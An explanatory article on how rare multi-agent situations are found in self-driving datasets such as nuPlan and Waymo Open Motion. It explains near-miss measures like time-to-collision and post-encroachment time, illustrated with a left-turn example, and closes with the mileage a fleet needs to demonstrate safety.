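# Rare multi-agent situations in driving datasets: how they are found and why they matter for safety

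## Driving logs, planners and what "long tail" means

Companies that build self-driving cars train and test them largely on recordings of earlier driving. Most of the recorded driving is routine, such as an empty lane, a queue at a red light or a row of parked cars. A small part shows rare multi-agent situations, where several agents want the same piece of road at about the same time in an unusual combination. An agent is any road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. These situations matter for safety out of proportion to their number because a driving system can do well on average while handling them badly.

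### From sensors to scenarios

A test car or robotaxi carries cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces). *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset and test suite built from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its full sensor data takes up more than 200 terabytes. The stored record of a drive, called a driving log, therefore also includes the position, heading and speed of everything around the car at each moment, which take up much less space and are easier to search.

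Software produces these tracks after the drive. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object in each lidar frame, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object. A third program then corrects the boxes using each object's whole track. Because the drive is over, the software can use later frames as well as earlier ones, which a car in traffic cannot do. The result is a list of boxes with velocities, ten times a second, laid over a map of lanes, crossings and stop signs. Software can also infer the state of traffic lights from the tracks. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari's team inferred a green light where vehicles were moving through a junction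 in the direction that the light controls, and a red one where they were slowing or standing in front of it.

A driving log has gaps and errors. A pedestrian behind a parked van has no track until a sensor detects her. Ivanovic, Song and colleagues (2023) compared eight datasets in *trajdata* and noted that when two bounding boxes overlap, the cause is usually a badly placed box rather than a crash. An apparent collision in a log therefore needs checking. Dataset makers also choose what to include. nuPlan, for example, leaves out night driving and heavy rain because they would have made the labels less accurate.

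The last step is to cut the log into scenarios, short stretches that researchers treat as single examples. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 of them, each 20 seconds long. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) cut 14,000 hours of Waymo driving into more than five million 10-second scenarios. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 59.8 million 30-second scenarios from 447,000 hours of driving.

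Human safety drivers did all the driving in that last collection, which is no longer typical of what Waymo records. The company wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage. By August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), automated software was reviewing millions of road miles a week for poor driving and feeding the results back into training. Whether a human or software drove matters to anyone who wants to copy the driving in a log. Karnchanachari and colleagues used only human drivers for nuPlan because a planner trained on automated driving may learn its faults.

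### A left turn

A car is waiting to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. It is the ego vehicle, the car whose driving somebody is recording, controlling or testing. An oncoming car is about to go straight through the junction. As the ego vehicle starts its turn, a pedestrian steps onto the crossing that the ego vehicle must drive over to leave the junction.

Either problem alone is routine. Ettinger and colleagues show a simpler scene of this kind from their dataset, in which a car waits until a pedestrian has fully crossed before it begins to turn. The left turn is awkward because the two problems are linked. If the ego vehicle goes ahead of the oncoming car and then has to stop for the pedestrian, it stops across the oncoming car's lane. A gap long enough for the turn may therefore be too short if the ego vehicle also has to wait.

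### Prediction and planning

Motion prediction forecasts where other agents will go in the next few seconds. The planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. The models that Baniodeh and colleagues studied use five seconds of history to forecast the next eleven.

A useful forecast of the left turn has to contain more than one future, since the oncoming car may hold its speed or slow to let the ego vehicle through. A model can forecast each agent separately or all of them jointly. Separate forecasts can give the probability that the oncoming car slows and the probability that the pedestrian keeps walking, but not the probability that both happen. Ettinger and colleagues argued that merges, lane changes and unprotected turns (turns across traffic without a green arrow) need joint forecasts. Baniodeh's team built joint futures for eight agents in small time steps. At each step, the model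 draws a move for every agent from probabilities that depend on the scene and on all the agents' earlier moves. The probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of these moves. An agent can therefore respond to another's move one step later, but not within the same step.

Engineers have traditionally built perception, prediction and planning as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move toward end-to-end systems, which engineers train as a whole for the final driving output. Many of these systems still represent objects and lanes internally, so the two designs overlap.

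Planners learn mainly by imitation or reinforcement. Imitation learning trains a planner to copy recorded expert driving, so engineers don't have to define good driving. But the copy is never exact, and Guan and colleagues describe how a small deviation can take the car into positions that rarely occur in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error, guided by a reward and usually in simulation. Waymo uses both simulated trial and error and lessons from its road logs.

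Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, drive all the vehicles, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated car one point for reaching its destination and took one away for a collision or for leaving the road. They point out that rewarding a car only for reaching its destination safely does not rule out getting there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of the same policy may cope well with such driving, but human drivers would not.

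### Testing without a road

An open-loop test compares a planned path with a reference path, usually the one a human took, without letting the planner drive. If the human driver in the left turn waited and the planner would have gone first, the test records the difference as a distance in metres between the two paths, but it doesn't show what would have happened next. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in simulation, so its errors affect what happens next.

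The simplest way to move the other agents in a closed-loop test is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded motion and do not react to the ego vehicle. If the planner turns where the recorded driver waited, an oncoming car keeps its recorded speed and may hit the ego vehicle, whereas a human driver would have braked. The first nuPlan paper (2021) cited earlier work in which the great majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation arose because the replayed traffic could not react. Because a replayed car can run into the ego vehicle from behind, Cornelisse and colleagues count the collisions that the ego vehicle caused separately from the rest.

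One remedy is to have the other vehicles react according to a formula. In nuPlan's reactive tests, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration to keep a safe gap to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded paths, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. In the left-turn example, the pedestrian would therefore keep walking at her recorded pace even with a car bearing down on her. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with learned reactive agents in the same benchmark. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that begins as a recorded encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to camera and lidar images produced by a generative model as the ego vehicle evades the driver. Terminology varies, and Waymo's August 2026 account calls log replay "open-loop simulation".

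Closed-loop tests are slower and harder to reproduce than open-loop ones, so it would help if open-loop scores predicted their results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM, which it treats as an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some planners changed places. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision part of the NAVSIM score, which matters most for studying dangerous encounters. Both figures come from a small sample.

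### How little happens in a log

Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo manually reviewed a random sample of the company's scenarios. In about half of them, the ego vehicle was the only moving road user. In another quarter, other road users were moving, but not necessarily close enough to affect it. By this rough estimate, the ego vehicle had another road user to respond to in perhaps one scenario in four.

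Ivanovic and colleagues found that 53.6% of agents in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset were stationary, many of them parked vehicles, even though the dataset's makers had searched a far larger body of driving for merges, turns and close encounters. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeats the figure as a share of vehicles, and as the highest among the datasets compared. The same count gave 17.5% for nuScenes, a smaller dataset from Boston and Singapore, and 0.1% for nuPlan. The cities in nuPlan, which include Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, do have parked cars, so much of the difference probably comes from which objects each dataset's makers kept and how they labelled them.

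Most moving agents move predictably. Ettinger and colleagues write that in the common case vehicles drive straight at a constant velocity, and Ivanovic's team found an overwhelming bias toward straight-line driving across the datasets they compared. Road users interact when the possibility that they will want the same space at the same time influences their behaviour. Jiang and colleagues note that a moving vehicle with a free road ahead need not be interacting with anyone. If a planner learns from every scenario equally, most of its training will be on this kind of driving.

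Stricter searches yield very little driving data. For *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that they estimated make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. They called these situations "long-tail", a term that needs careful interpretation.

### Three meanings of "long tail"

The term "long tail" comes from the shape of a chart that orders kinds of driving situations from most to least common. The frequency curve drops steeply, then stays low across a great many kinds that each hardly ever occur. Together, these rare situations are still too numerous to ignore.

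Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, used simple arithmetic to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Suppose a fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so that a billion miles of testing produces about a thousand. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, each will have turned up about ten times, and with luck the engineers will have fixed them all. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, the fleet will have met about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

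Koopman's surprises are rare, unsafe, and situations the system is unprepared for. Much of the literature since has used "long tail" for any one of these properties as if it implied the other two. But rarity is measured by counting how often a situation occurs, while difficulty depends on the system that has to handle it, and danger depends on how close it comes to injuring someone.

Xu and colleagues use a flock of birds on the road as an example of a rare situation, but it need not be dangerous. In the *nuReasoning* dataset (2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and answers in text) rates driving clips, assessing rarity and safety separately before giving an overall score from 1 to 10. Its instructions require a lower score when an unusual object is visible but does not change what the ego vehicle does. A clip of birds that fly off before the vehicle needs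 to slow would therefore score lower, even if such clips are rare.

Motorway cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle, are common, yet they form one of the eleven categories in Waymo's long-tail dataset, alongside debris and animals on the road. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes them as frequent and definitely risky. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) drew 414,770 of them from a single programme of recorded everyday driving at the University of Michigan. In the small freeway experiment of *CAN Coach* (2021), each driver met an average of 2.6 in just under an hour, on a road the researchers had chosen for being remote. Most cut-ins cause no harm, but at speed they leave little room for error. Xu's team filtered the candidates for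 the Waymo dataset by rule and by human review, so the rare events in it are the cut-ins that passed the filter, not cut-ins in general.

How difficult a situation is for a given system is separate from how rare or dangerous it is. An ordinary merge onto a busy road, with adequate gaps and normal behaviour from other drivers, may defeat one planner because its training data held few merges, while another planner completes it without trouble. Neither counting merges nor measuring how close the vehicles came in the original recording would reveal this difference. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that motion-prediction researchers often identify "long-tail" cases by a model's own errors, yet a case that is hard for one model may be trivial for another. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Waymo's deployed vehicles had trouble getting around school buses, even though these are a common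 sight.

Two papers disagree on whether night driving is long-tail, and both positions are defensible. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night scenes as long-tail data because about 88% of the scenarios in nuScenes took place by day. It counts overtaking and lane changes as long-tail for a similar reason, because they are infrequent. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) classes night driving as a common scenario that is hard to drive, and uses "long-tail" for a different class of infrequent events.

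The field has no agreed definition of "long tail". Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, noted that people discussed the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it, and usually meant a seemingly endless supply of improbable, safety-critical scenarios. Rao and colleagues found that little had changed four years later. Some papers deliberately combine rarity with importance to safety. *Dash2Sim* (2026) defines long-tail scenarios as those that occur rarely but determine whether a system is safe, and *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) treats "corner case" and "long-tail event" as synonyms for a safety-critical scenario. Definitions of "edge case" and "corner case" also vary. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value of one parameter, and a corner case as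 a combination of such values. A definition collected in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) counts any rare situation that needs specific design attention as an edge case, and describes corner cases as made up of normal operating conditions.

Rao's team responded by scoring each recorded movement on three scales: how badly a prediction model forecast it, its risk of collision, and its complexity. The top 5% on each scale contained different kinds of situation. Separate scores are more useful than one combined label, though the first score still depends on the model that made the forecasts.

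For the left turn, too, rarity, difficulty for the planner and danger need to be treated separately. Left turns across traffic and pedestrians on crossings are both common. A pedestrian stepping out just as a turn begins must be less common, but how much less depends on how narrowly the category is defined. A cautious planner might handle the situation by waiting for both the oncoming traffic and the pedestrian to clear, while one that had learned to take the first gap would be caught in the oncoming lane. The danger in any recorded instance depends on distances, speeds and timing, and judging it requires a measure of how close the road users came to colliding.

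## Time-to-collision and other near-miss measures

Long before there were self-driving cars to test, traffic engineers needed to measure how close road users came to colliding, because crashes are too rare to count quickly. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong write in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that even a busy city junction may need several years of observation to give a usable crash record. From the late 1960s engineers therefore also counted traffic conflicts, encounters in which two road users would be at risk of colliding if neither changed speed or direction. A near-miss is an encounter that came close to a collision by a stated measure and threshold, so changing either one changes which encounters in a driving log count as near-misses.

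### Time-to-collision

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed grading traffic events by the time left until the two vehicles collide. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For one car following another in the same lane,

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

The gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the follower drives at 20 m/s, the leader at 12 m/s and the gap is 24 m, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the TTC is 24/8 = 3 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite. Infinite values are hard to average or feed into a model, so many researchers use the inverse, 1/TTC, which is zero when the gap isn't closing and grows as a collision gets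 nearer. For example, *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1/TTC as one component of a score for unusual motion.

TTC changes from moment to moment, so researchers have to choose one value to represent the whole encounter. Hayward plotted TTC against time and showed that it fell to a minimum, then rose after a driver took evasive action. He used the minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) also used the minimum, for simulated motorway drives. Swedish researchers instead used the TTC when a road user began to brake or swerve, a value now called time-to-accident.

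The two choices can give very different results. Suppose the follower in the example brakes at once, at a steady 1.4 m/s², while the leader holds its speed. The time-to-accident is 3 seconds. Because the braking is gentle, the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed for most of the encounter, and TTC falls to about 1.3 seconds before it recovers. At that point the cars are 2.3 m apart and closing at only 1.8 m/s. With a 1.5-second threshold, the encounter counts as a near-miss by minimum TTC but not by time-to-accident.

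A single value also leaves out how long the danger lasted. Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022), in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, describe two measures from 2001 that include it. Time-exposed TTC adds up the seconds that TTC spends below a threshold. Time-integrated TTC adds up how far TTC is below the threshold over the same period. Suppose TTC stays at 2 seconds for one second in a brief encounter, and at 2.5 seconds for four seconds in a longer one. The brief encounter has the lower minimum, but with a 3-second threshold the longer one has four times the exposure and twice the integrated shortfall (0.5 × 4 = 2, against 1 × 1 = 1).

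### Required deceleration

Another way to grade the same encounter is by how hard the follower would have to brake. Steady braking at a rate *a* removes a closing speed *v* while the gap shrinks by *v*²/2*a*. For the cars not to touch, that distance must fit within the gap, so the lowest deceleration that avoids a crash is

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the example, the required deceleration is 64/48, or 1.33 m/s², which is gentle braking. The formula applies when the follower brakes immediately and the leader keeps its speed. If the follower takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 16 m and the required deceleration rises to 2 m/s².

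Required deceleration also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so situations with the same TTC can require very different braking. With a TTC of 3 seconds, the required deceleration is 1.33 m/s² at a closing speed of 8 m/s and 4 m/s² at 24 m/s. Davis and colleagues recount that Swedish researchers found a fixed TTC threshold was no longer enough when they took their method from an urban junction to rural ones. The researchers eventually graded severity by TTC divided by closing speed, which falls as the required deceleration rises.

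American work on collision warnings developed a similar scale from experiments in driving simulators and on test tracks. It placed the rough boundary between near-crash and crash conditions at a required deceleration of 0.65 g, about 6.4 m/s². A car closing at 8 m/s reaches that boundary at a gap of 5 m.

Davis and colleagues generalised the idea by grading encounters by the smallest evasive action that would have prevented a crash. The scale runs from encounters that needed no action to those in which no available action would have been enough. This measure is closer than a time in seconds to what people usually mean by a near-miss, but it requires a model of what each driver could have done, including how quickly they could have reacted.

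None of these measures shows how bad the crash would have been. Researchers can estimate this with Delta-V, the change in each vehicle's speed in the collision. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) computes it from the two vehicles' masses and their speeds just before impact. If a 1.5-tonne car runs into a 15-tonne lorry at a closing speed of 8 m/s and the two move on together, the car's speed changes by 7.3 m/s and the lorry's by 0.7 m/s, although both had the same TTC before the crash.

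### Post-encroachment time

The formulas above suit vehicles in one lane. When paths cross, as in the left turn, researchers often use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next entering it. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that PET is measured from what happened, unlike TTC, which depends on a prediction. PET needs only two recorded times, with no assumption of constant speed, and can be calculated even when the road users aren't on a collision course.

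Suppose the ego vehicle turns ahead of the oncoming car. Its rear bumper clears the oncoming lane 4.0 seconds after it starts to turn, and the oncoming car enters their shared patch of road at 5.2 seconds, so the post-encroachment time (PET) for the two cars is 1.2 seconds. The pedestrian leaves the ego vehicle's path at 2.9 seconds, and the ego vehicle reaches the pedestrian crossing at 3.6 seconds, so their PET is 0.7 seconds.

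Each value describes one pair of road users, and neither shows how the two conflicts are linked. If the pedestrian had walked more slowly, the ego vehicle would probably still have been in the oncoming lane when the other car arrived.

A low PET can also come from good timing. The transport consultancy Kittelson gives the example of a driver who turns left just after an oncoming vehicle has passed. The turn is legal and safe, but the PET may be under two seconds, a common threshold for a potential conflict. If the ego vehicle waits for the oncoming car and enters the shared patch 0.8 seconds after it leaves, the PET is lower than the 1.2 seconds for turning in front of it, even though the oncoming car is already driving away. Kittelson recommends that people check what the software finds.

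PET can also be long in a near miss. If the oncoming driver makes an emergency stop just short of the ego vehicle, waits for it to clear the lane and then drives on, the oncoming car may reach the conflict point, where the two paths cross, several seconds after the ego vehicle has left it. TTC, by contrast, would have fallen sharply before the driver braked. PET is known only after the second road user has arrived, so a car cannot use it to decide whether to brake. A predictive variant avoids this by estimating, at each moment, when the second road user will reach the conflict point.

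### TTC in two dimensions

The car-following formula for TTC applies only to vehicles in the same lane, so it gives no value for a car drifting in from the next lane. Two-dimensional TTC covers such cases by projecting the outlines of both vehicles forward and finding when they would first overlap.

Guo and colleagues do this with two calculations, one lengthwise and one sideways. For example, two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, are in neighbouring lanes, with their centres 17 m apart lengthwise and 3.5 m apart sideways. The rear car is 4 m/s faster, and the front car is drifting toward the rear car's lane at 0.6 m/s. The 12 m gap between their bumpers closes in 3 seconds. By then the centres are 1.7 m apart sideways, less than the width of a car, so the calculation gives a rear-end collision with a TTC of 3 seconds.

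If the drift is 0.4 m/s instead, the centres are still 2.3 m apart sideways after 3 seconds, and the faster car starts to draw alongside. The 1.5 m of sideways clearance runs out after 3.75 seconds, when the cars are next to each other, so the calculation gives a sideswipe. The 0.2 m/s difference in sideways speed, which is easily within the error of a noisy track, changes the predicted type of crash.

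Other versions of TTC handle vehicles at any angle. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes software that searches simulated traffic for conflicts. The software projects a pair of vehicles along their paths by the longest TTC of interest and, if they overlap, shortens the projection until they no longer do. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) covers lorries with trailers, which bend in the middle and so do not fit a single rectangle.

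In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied a more detailed near-miss measure to Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving logs. They assumed that each vehicle would keep its steering angle and acceleration, so the predicted path of a turning car is a curve rather than a straight line. They also checked whether predicted paths would hit kerbs or central reservations, which let them find near-misses involving only one vehicle.

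The study's overlap test is less complete than its motion model. As described, the program compares each corner of one car with each corner of the other and reports contact when any two nearly coincide. It could miss a typical left-turn crash, in which the front of one car hits the middle of the other's side and the corners may never come close. Checking for any overlap between the cars' rectangles would find that collision. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists, so it would have covered only half of the left-turn example.

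### Where thresholds come from

The 1.5-second threshold comes from the Swedish studies at an urban junction, which used it to define a serious conflict. Researchers have often justified it as roughly the time a driver needs to react. The Federal Highway Administration adopted the same value in its software. Later studies, including *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment of a Vehicle-to-Infrastructure based Road Hazard Warning system* (2020), took the value from that software.

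Research on collision-avoidance systems has used a higher TTC threshold, 4 seconds, to separate safe situations from uncomfortable ones. A threshold of 3 seconds works as an early filter, since most drivers could still brake without difficulty. Van der Horst drew on several observation studies in *Time related measures for modelling risk in driver behaviour* to look for the minimum TTC that separates normal encounters from critical ones.

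A search with a fixed TTC threshold will mix mild encounters at low speed with emergencies at high speed. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a closing speed of 8 m/s requires a deceleration of 2.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking, while a closing speed of 20 m/s requires 6.7 m/s², which is beyond the 0.65 g boundary from the American experiments.

Raising the threshold can only add events, because every encounter that falls below 1.5 seconds also falls below 3. How many it adds depends on the traffic and on how the data was produced. Federal Highway Administration researchers modelled the same junctions in four commercial and academic traffic simulators and analysed the results with their conflict software. For the morning peak hour at one junction, a single run of each simulator produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts. The junction and the hour were the same, so the 25-fold range must come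 largely from how the simulators made vehicles drive. A count of near-misses from simulated traffic is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

Recorded traffic has its own version of this problem. Shang and Li (2026), in *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, mounted a lidar at a junction in New York City and searched its tracks for near-misses. They listed five pairs of road users from one run:

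| Pair | Lowest TTC (seconds) | Smallest separation (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry and bicycle | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Lorry and lorry | 0.13 | −4.02 |
| Car and bicycle | 0.46 | 5.87 |
| Car and car | 2.56 | 12.56 |
| Lorry and car | 1.25 | 5.01 |

A TTC threshold of 1 second would keep three of the five pairs, 1.5 seconds would keep four, and 3 seconds would keep all five. But the car and bicycle with a TTC under half a second never came within 5 m of each other.

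Shang and Li's "TTC" is the time until the centres of two road users will be closest, assuming constant velocities, whether or not the road users would touch. It therefore falls to zero as two cars draw level, even if they are passing safely in opposite directions. Shang and Li also check separation for this reason, but that measure is crude too. It surrounds each vehicle with a circle large enough to contain it, so the circles around two long lorries can overlap by 4 m while the lorries drive safely side by side.

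### A near-miss from the side

The lorry and bicycle in the table had a real near-miss, which Shang and Li studied in detail using hand-labelled tracks. In those tracks the overall TTC fell from above 2 seconds to 0.62 seconds. When they calculated TTC only along the lorry's direction of travel, it never fell below about 3.1 seconds, so by that measure the lorry had plenty of time to brake.

Shang and Li conclude that the danger came from the bicycle crossing rapidly from the side. A search using only lengthwise TTC, with a threshold of 1.5 or even 3 seconds, would have missed the encounter. Comparing lengthwise TTC with overall TTC also helps explain what happened. When both are low, the vehicle is running out of room to brake. When only overall TTC is low, another road user is approaching from the side, and braking earlier may not be the best response.

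The figure of 3.1 seconds somewhat overstates the lengthwise margin, because the calculation uses the distance from the centre of the lorry to the centre of the bicycle, which includes several metres of the lorry itself. Even so, the difference between 3.1 and 0.62 seconds is large enough that the explanation may well still be right.

This encounter was the only near-miss that reviewers confirmed in 26 decisions over four rounds. They judged another candidate borderline and deferred a third until the measurements improved. The first round of ten cases contained no near-misses, and the main problem was that the tracker had split single road users into several pieces. In the next ten, the main problem was low TTC values for road users who were almost stationary or giving way. Later rounds revealed unstable bounding boxes and supposed conflicts between vehicles in different lanes.

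The system reported 604 near-misses when run automatically on 16,000 lidar frames. At ten frames a second, that is less than 27 minutes of traffic, or a near-miss every 2.6 seconds on average. Nobody checked these events one by one, and given the manual reviews, many were probably false. Shang and Li treat the number only as a sign that conflicts recur in the same part of the junction.

### What constant motion leaves out

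Few drivers would call it safe to follow 6 m behind another car at 30 m/s (just over 100 km/h). But if both cars are travelling at that speed, the gap isn't closing, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero.

A car following closely may hit the leader if the leader brakes. Davis and colleagues use a simple model of rear-end crashes that compares the two cars' stopping distances. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the follower needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels before its driver reacts. At 30 m/s, it covers a 6 m gap in 0.2 seconds, so it will hit the leader if its driver takes longer than that to react. The time the follower takes to cover the gap at its present speed is called the time headway, and here it is short whether or not the gap is closing.

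A similar weakness appears in the left turn. While the ego vehicle waits to turn, its speed is zero, so a constant-speed projection keeps it stationary and shows no conflict with the oncoming car or with a pedestrian standing on the kerb. Both conflicts appear only when the ego vehicle and the pedestrian start to move, and a good driver would have allowed for them before then.

TTC also depends on the quality of the tracks. With a gap of 24 m and a true closing speed of 8 m/s, an error of up to 1 m/s in the measured speed gives a TTC between 2.7 and 3.4 seconds. If the true closing speed is 1 m/s, the same error gives anything from 12 seconds to infinity. Errors in distance matter most when the road users are close. The smallest separation between the lorry and bicycle was 0.20 m in Shang and Li's automatic tracks and 0.81 m in the tracks labelled by people. TTC cannot be calculated for road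 users the sensors have not yet detected.

Several remedies keep the basic idea of TTC but change the assumed motion. Guo and colleagues describe one version that includes the vehicles' acceleration and another that calculates TTC after a hypothetical disturbance to the leading car, such as sudden braking. With this braking, the two cars at 30 m/s have a finite TTC, but its value depends on how hard the analyst assumes the leading car brakes. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for deriving measures that express risk as a probability, which avoids assuming a single future.

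### Combining physical and perceived risk

In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a more thorough replacement for TTC. They used two datasets rich in interactions. INTERACTION covers merges, roundabouts and junctions in several countries. FLUID records urban junctions with traffic lights, and about a quarter of its vehicles were involved in potential conflicts.

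Xiong's team found that inverse TTC had a median of zero, so it indicated no risk in at least half of the scenarios. Its mean was 18.13. If the unit is "per second", that mean corresponds to a TTC of about a twentieth of a second, so a few extreme values must account for most of it. Inverse TTC can identify a few encounters on the verge of collision, but it cannot usefully rank the other scenarios.

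Their own score multiplies two quantities. The first is the risk a driver would perceive, modelled as a zone in front of the car. The risk is highest close to the bumper, and the zone reaches further at higher speeds and widens when the driver steers. The second is how severe a collision would be, which rises with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and the speed difference between the two vehicles. The score adds up the contributions of all surrounding road users, so a three-way conflict does not have to be split into separate pairs.

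The median of this score was 7.41, compared with a median of zero for inverse TTC, which Xiong and colleagues present as an advantage. However, part of the difference comes from a fixed baseline term in the formula. This term keeps the risk above zero even for slow or stationary vehicles, so a score above zero is not necessarily informative.

A better test is whether the score ranks dangerous scenarios above safe ones. To make screening fast, the researchers trained a neural network on INTERACTION to predict the score from a short history of the traffic, then tested it on FLUID, which has risk labels. They compared it with PET, required deceleration, time headway and PODAR, an earlier model of collision risk. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous scenario ranks above a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is no better than chance), and the share of top-ranked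 scenarios that were real hazards.

| Measure | AUC | Hazards in top 100 | Hazards in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.501 | 67% | 58.4% |
| Required deceleration | 0.493 | 72% | 59.3% |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 98% | 73.2% |
| PODAR | 0.726 | 89% | 76.8% |
| Combined risk, predicted by the network | 0.792 | 95% | 79.9% |

The combined score was best overall and in the top 1,000. In the top 100, time headway, which takes only one division to calculate, did slightly better. An engineer who wants a short list of dangerous scenarios to review by hand might reasonably start with headway, at least at junctions like these. PET and required deceleration ranked scenarios about as well as chance. The comparison did not include TTC, so the results do not show how much better the new score is than TTC at finding hazards.

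Xiong and colleagues also plotted the measures over time for one safe car-following case and one rear-end collision. Inverse TTC did not jump until just before the impact, while their score began rising about three seconds earlier. This earlier rise would be useful in a warning system, but one collision is not enough to estimate how often the score would rise when no collision was about to happen.

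The test data also contained an unusually high share of hazards. PET's ranking was effectively random, yet 58% of its top 1,000 scenarios were labeled hazardous, which suggests that more than half of all the test scenarios were. The network's 79.9% is therefore a real but moderate improvement. Hazards are far rarer in ordinary driving logs, so the same network would have many more safe scenarios to rank wrongly, and the share of real hazards near the top of its list would probably be much lower.

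## Whether near-misses can stand in for crashes

Near-misses are far more common than crashes, but they can replace crashes as evidence only if the two are consistently correlated. One reason to use them is that a fleet would have to drive a very long distance to show directly how often its cars kill someone.

### How many miles a direct test takes

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fleet with no deaths can show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *p* once that probability has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

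miles needed = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The usual benchmark is the national death rate published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) gives 275 million miles, based on the 2013 rate of 1.09. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

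NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the first-half rate is usually lower than the full-year rate (1.05 against 1.10 in 2025), so the full-year figure is the better benchmark. The requirement varies more by state, since estimated rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, which correspond to 637 million and 188 million miles.

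All these figures assume that nobody dies during the test. After a single death, the same fleet would need about 431 million miles to support the same claim against the 2025 rate. Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The arithmetic also treats each death as a separate event. One crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are rarer than deaths and the true requirement is somewhat higher.

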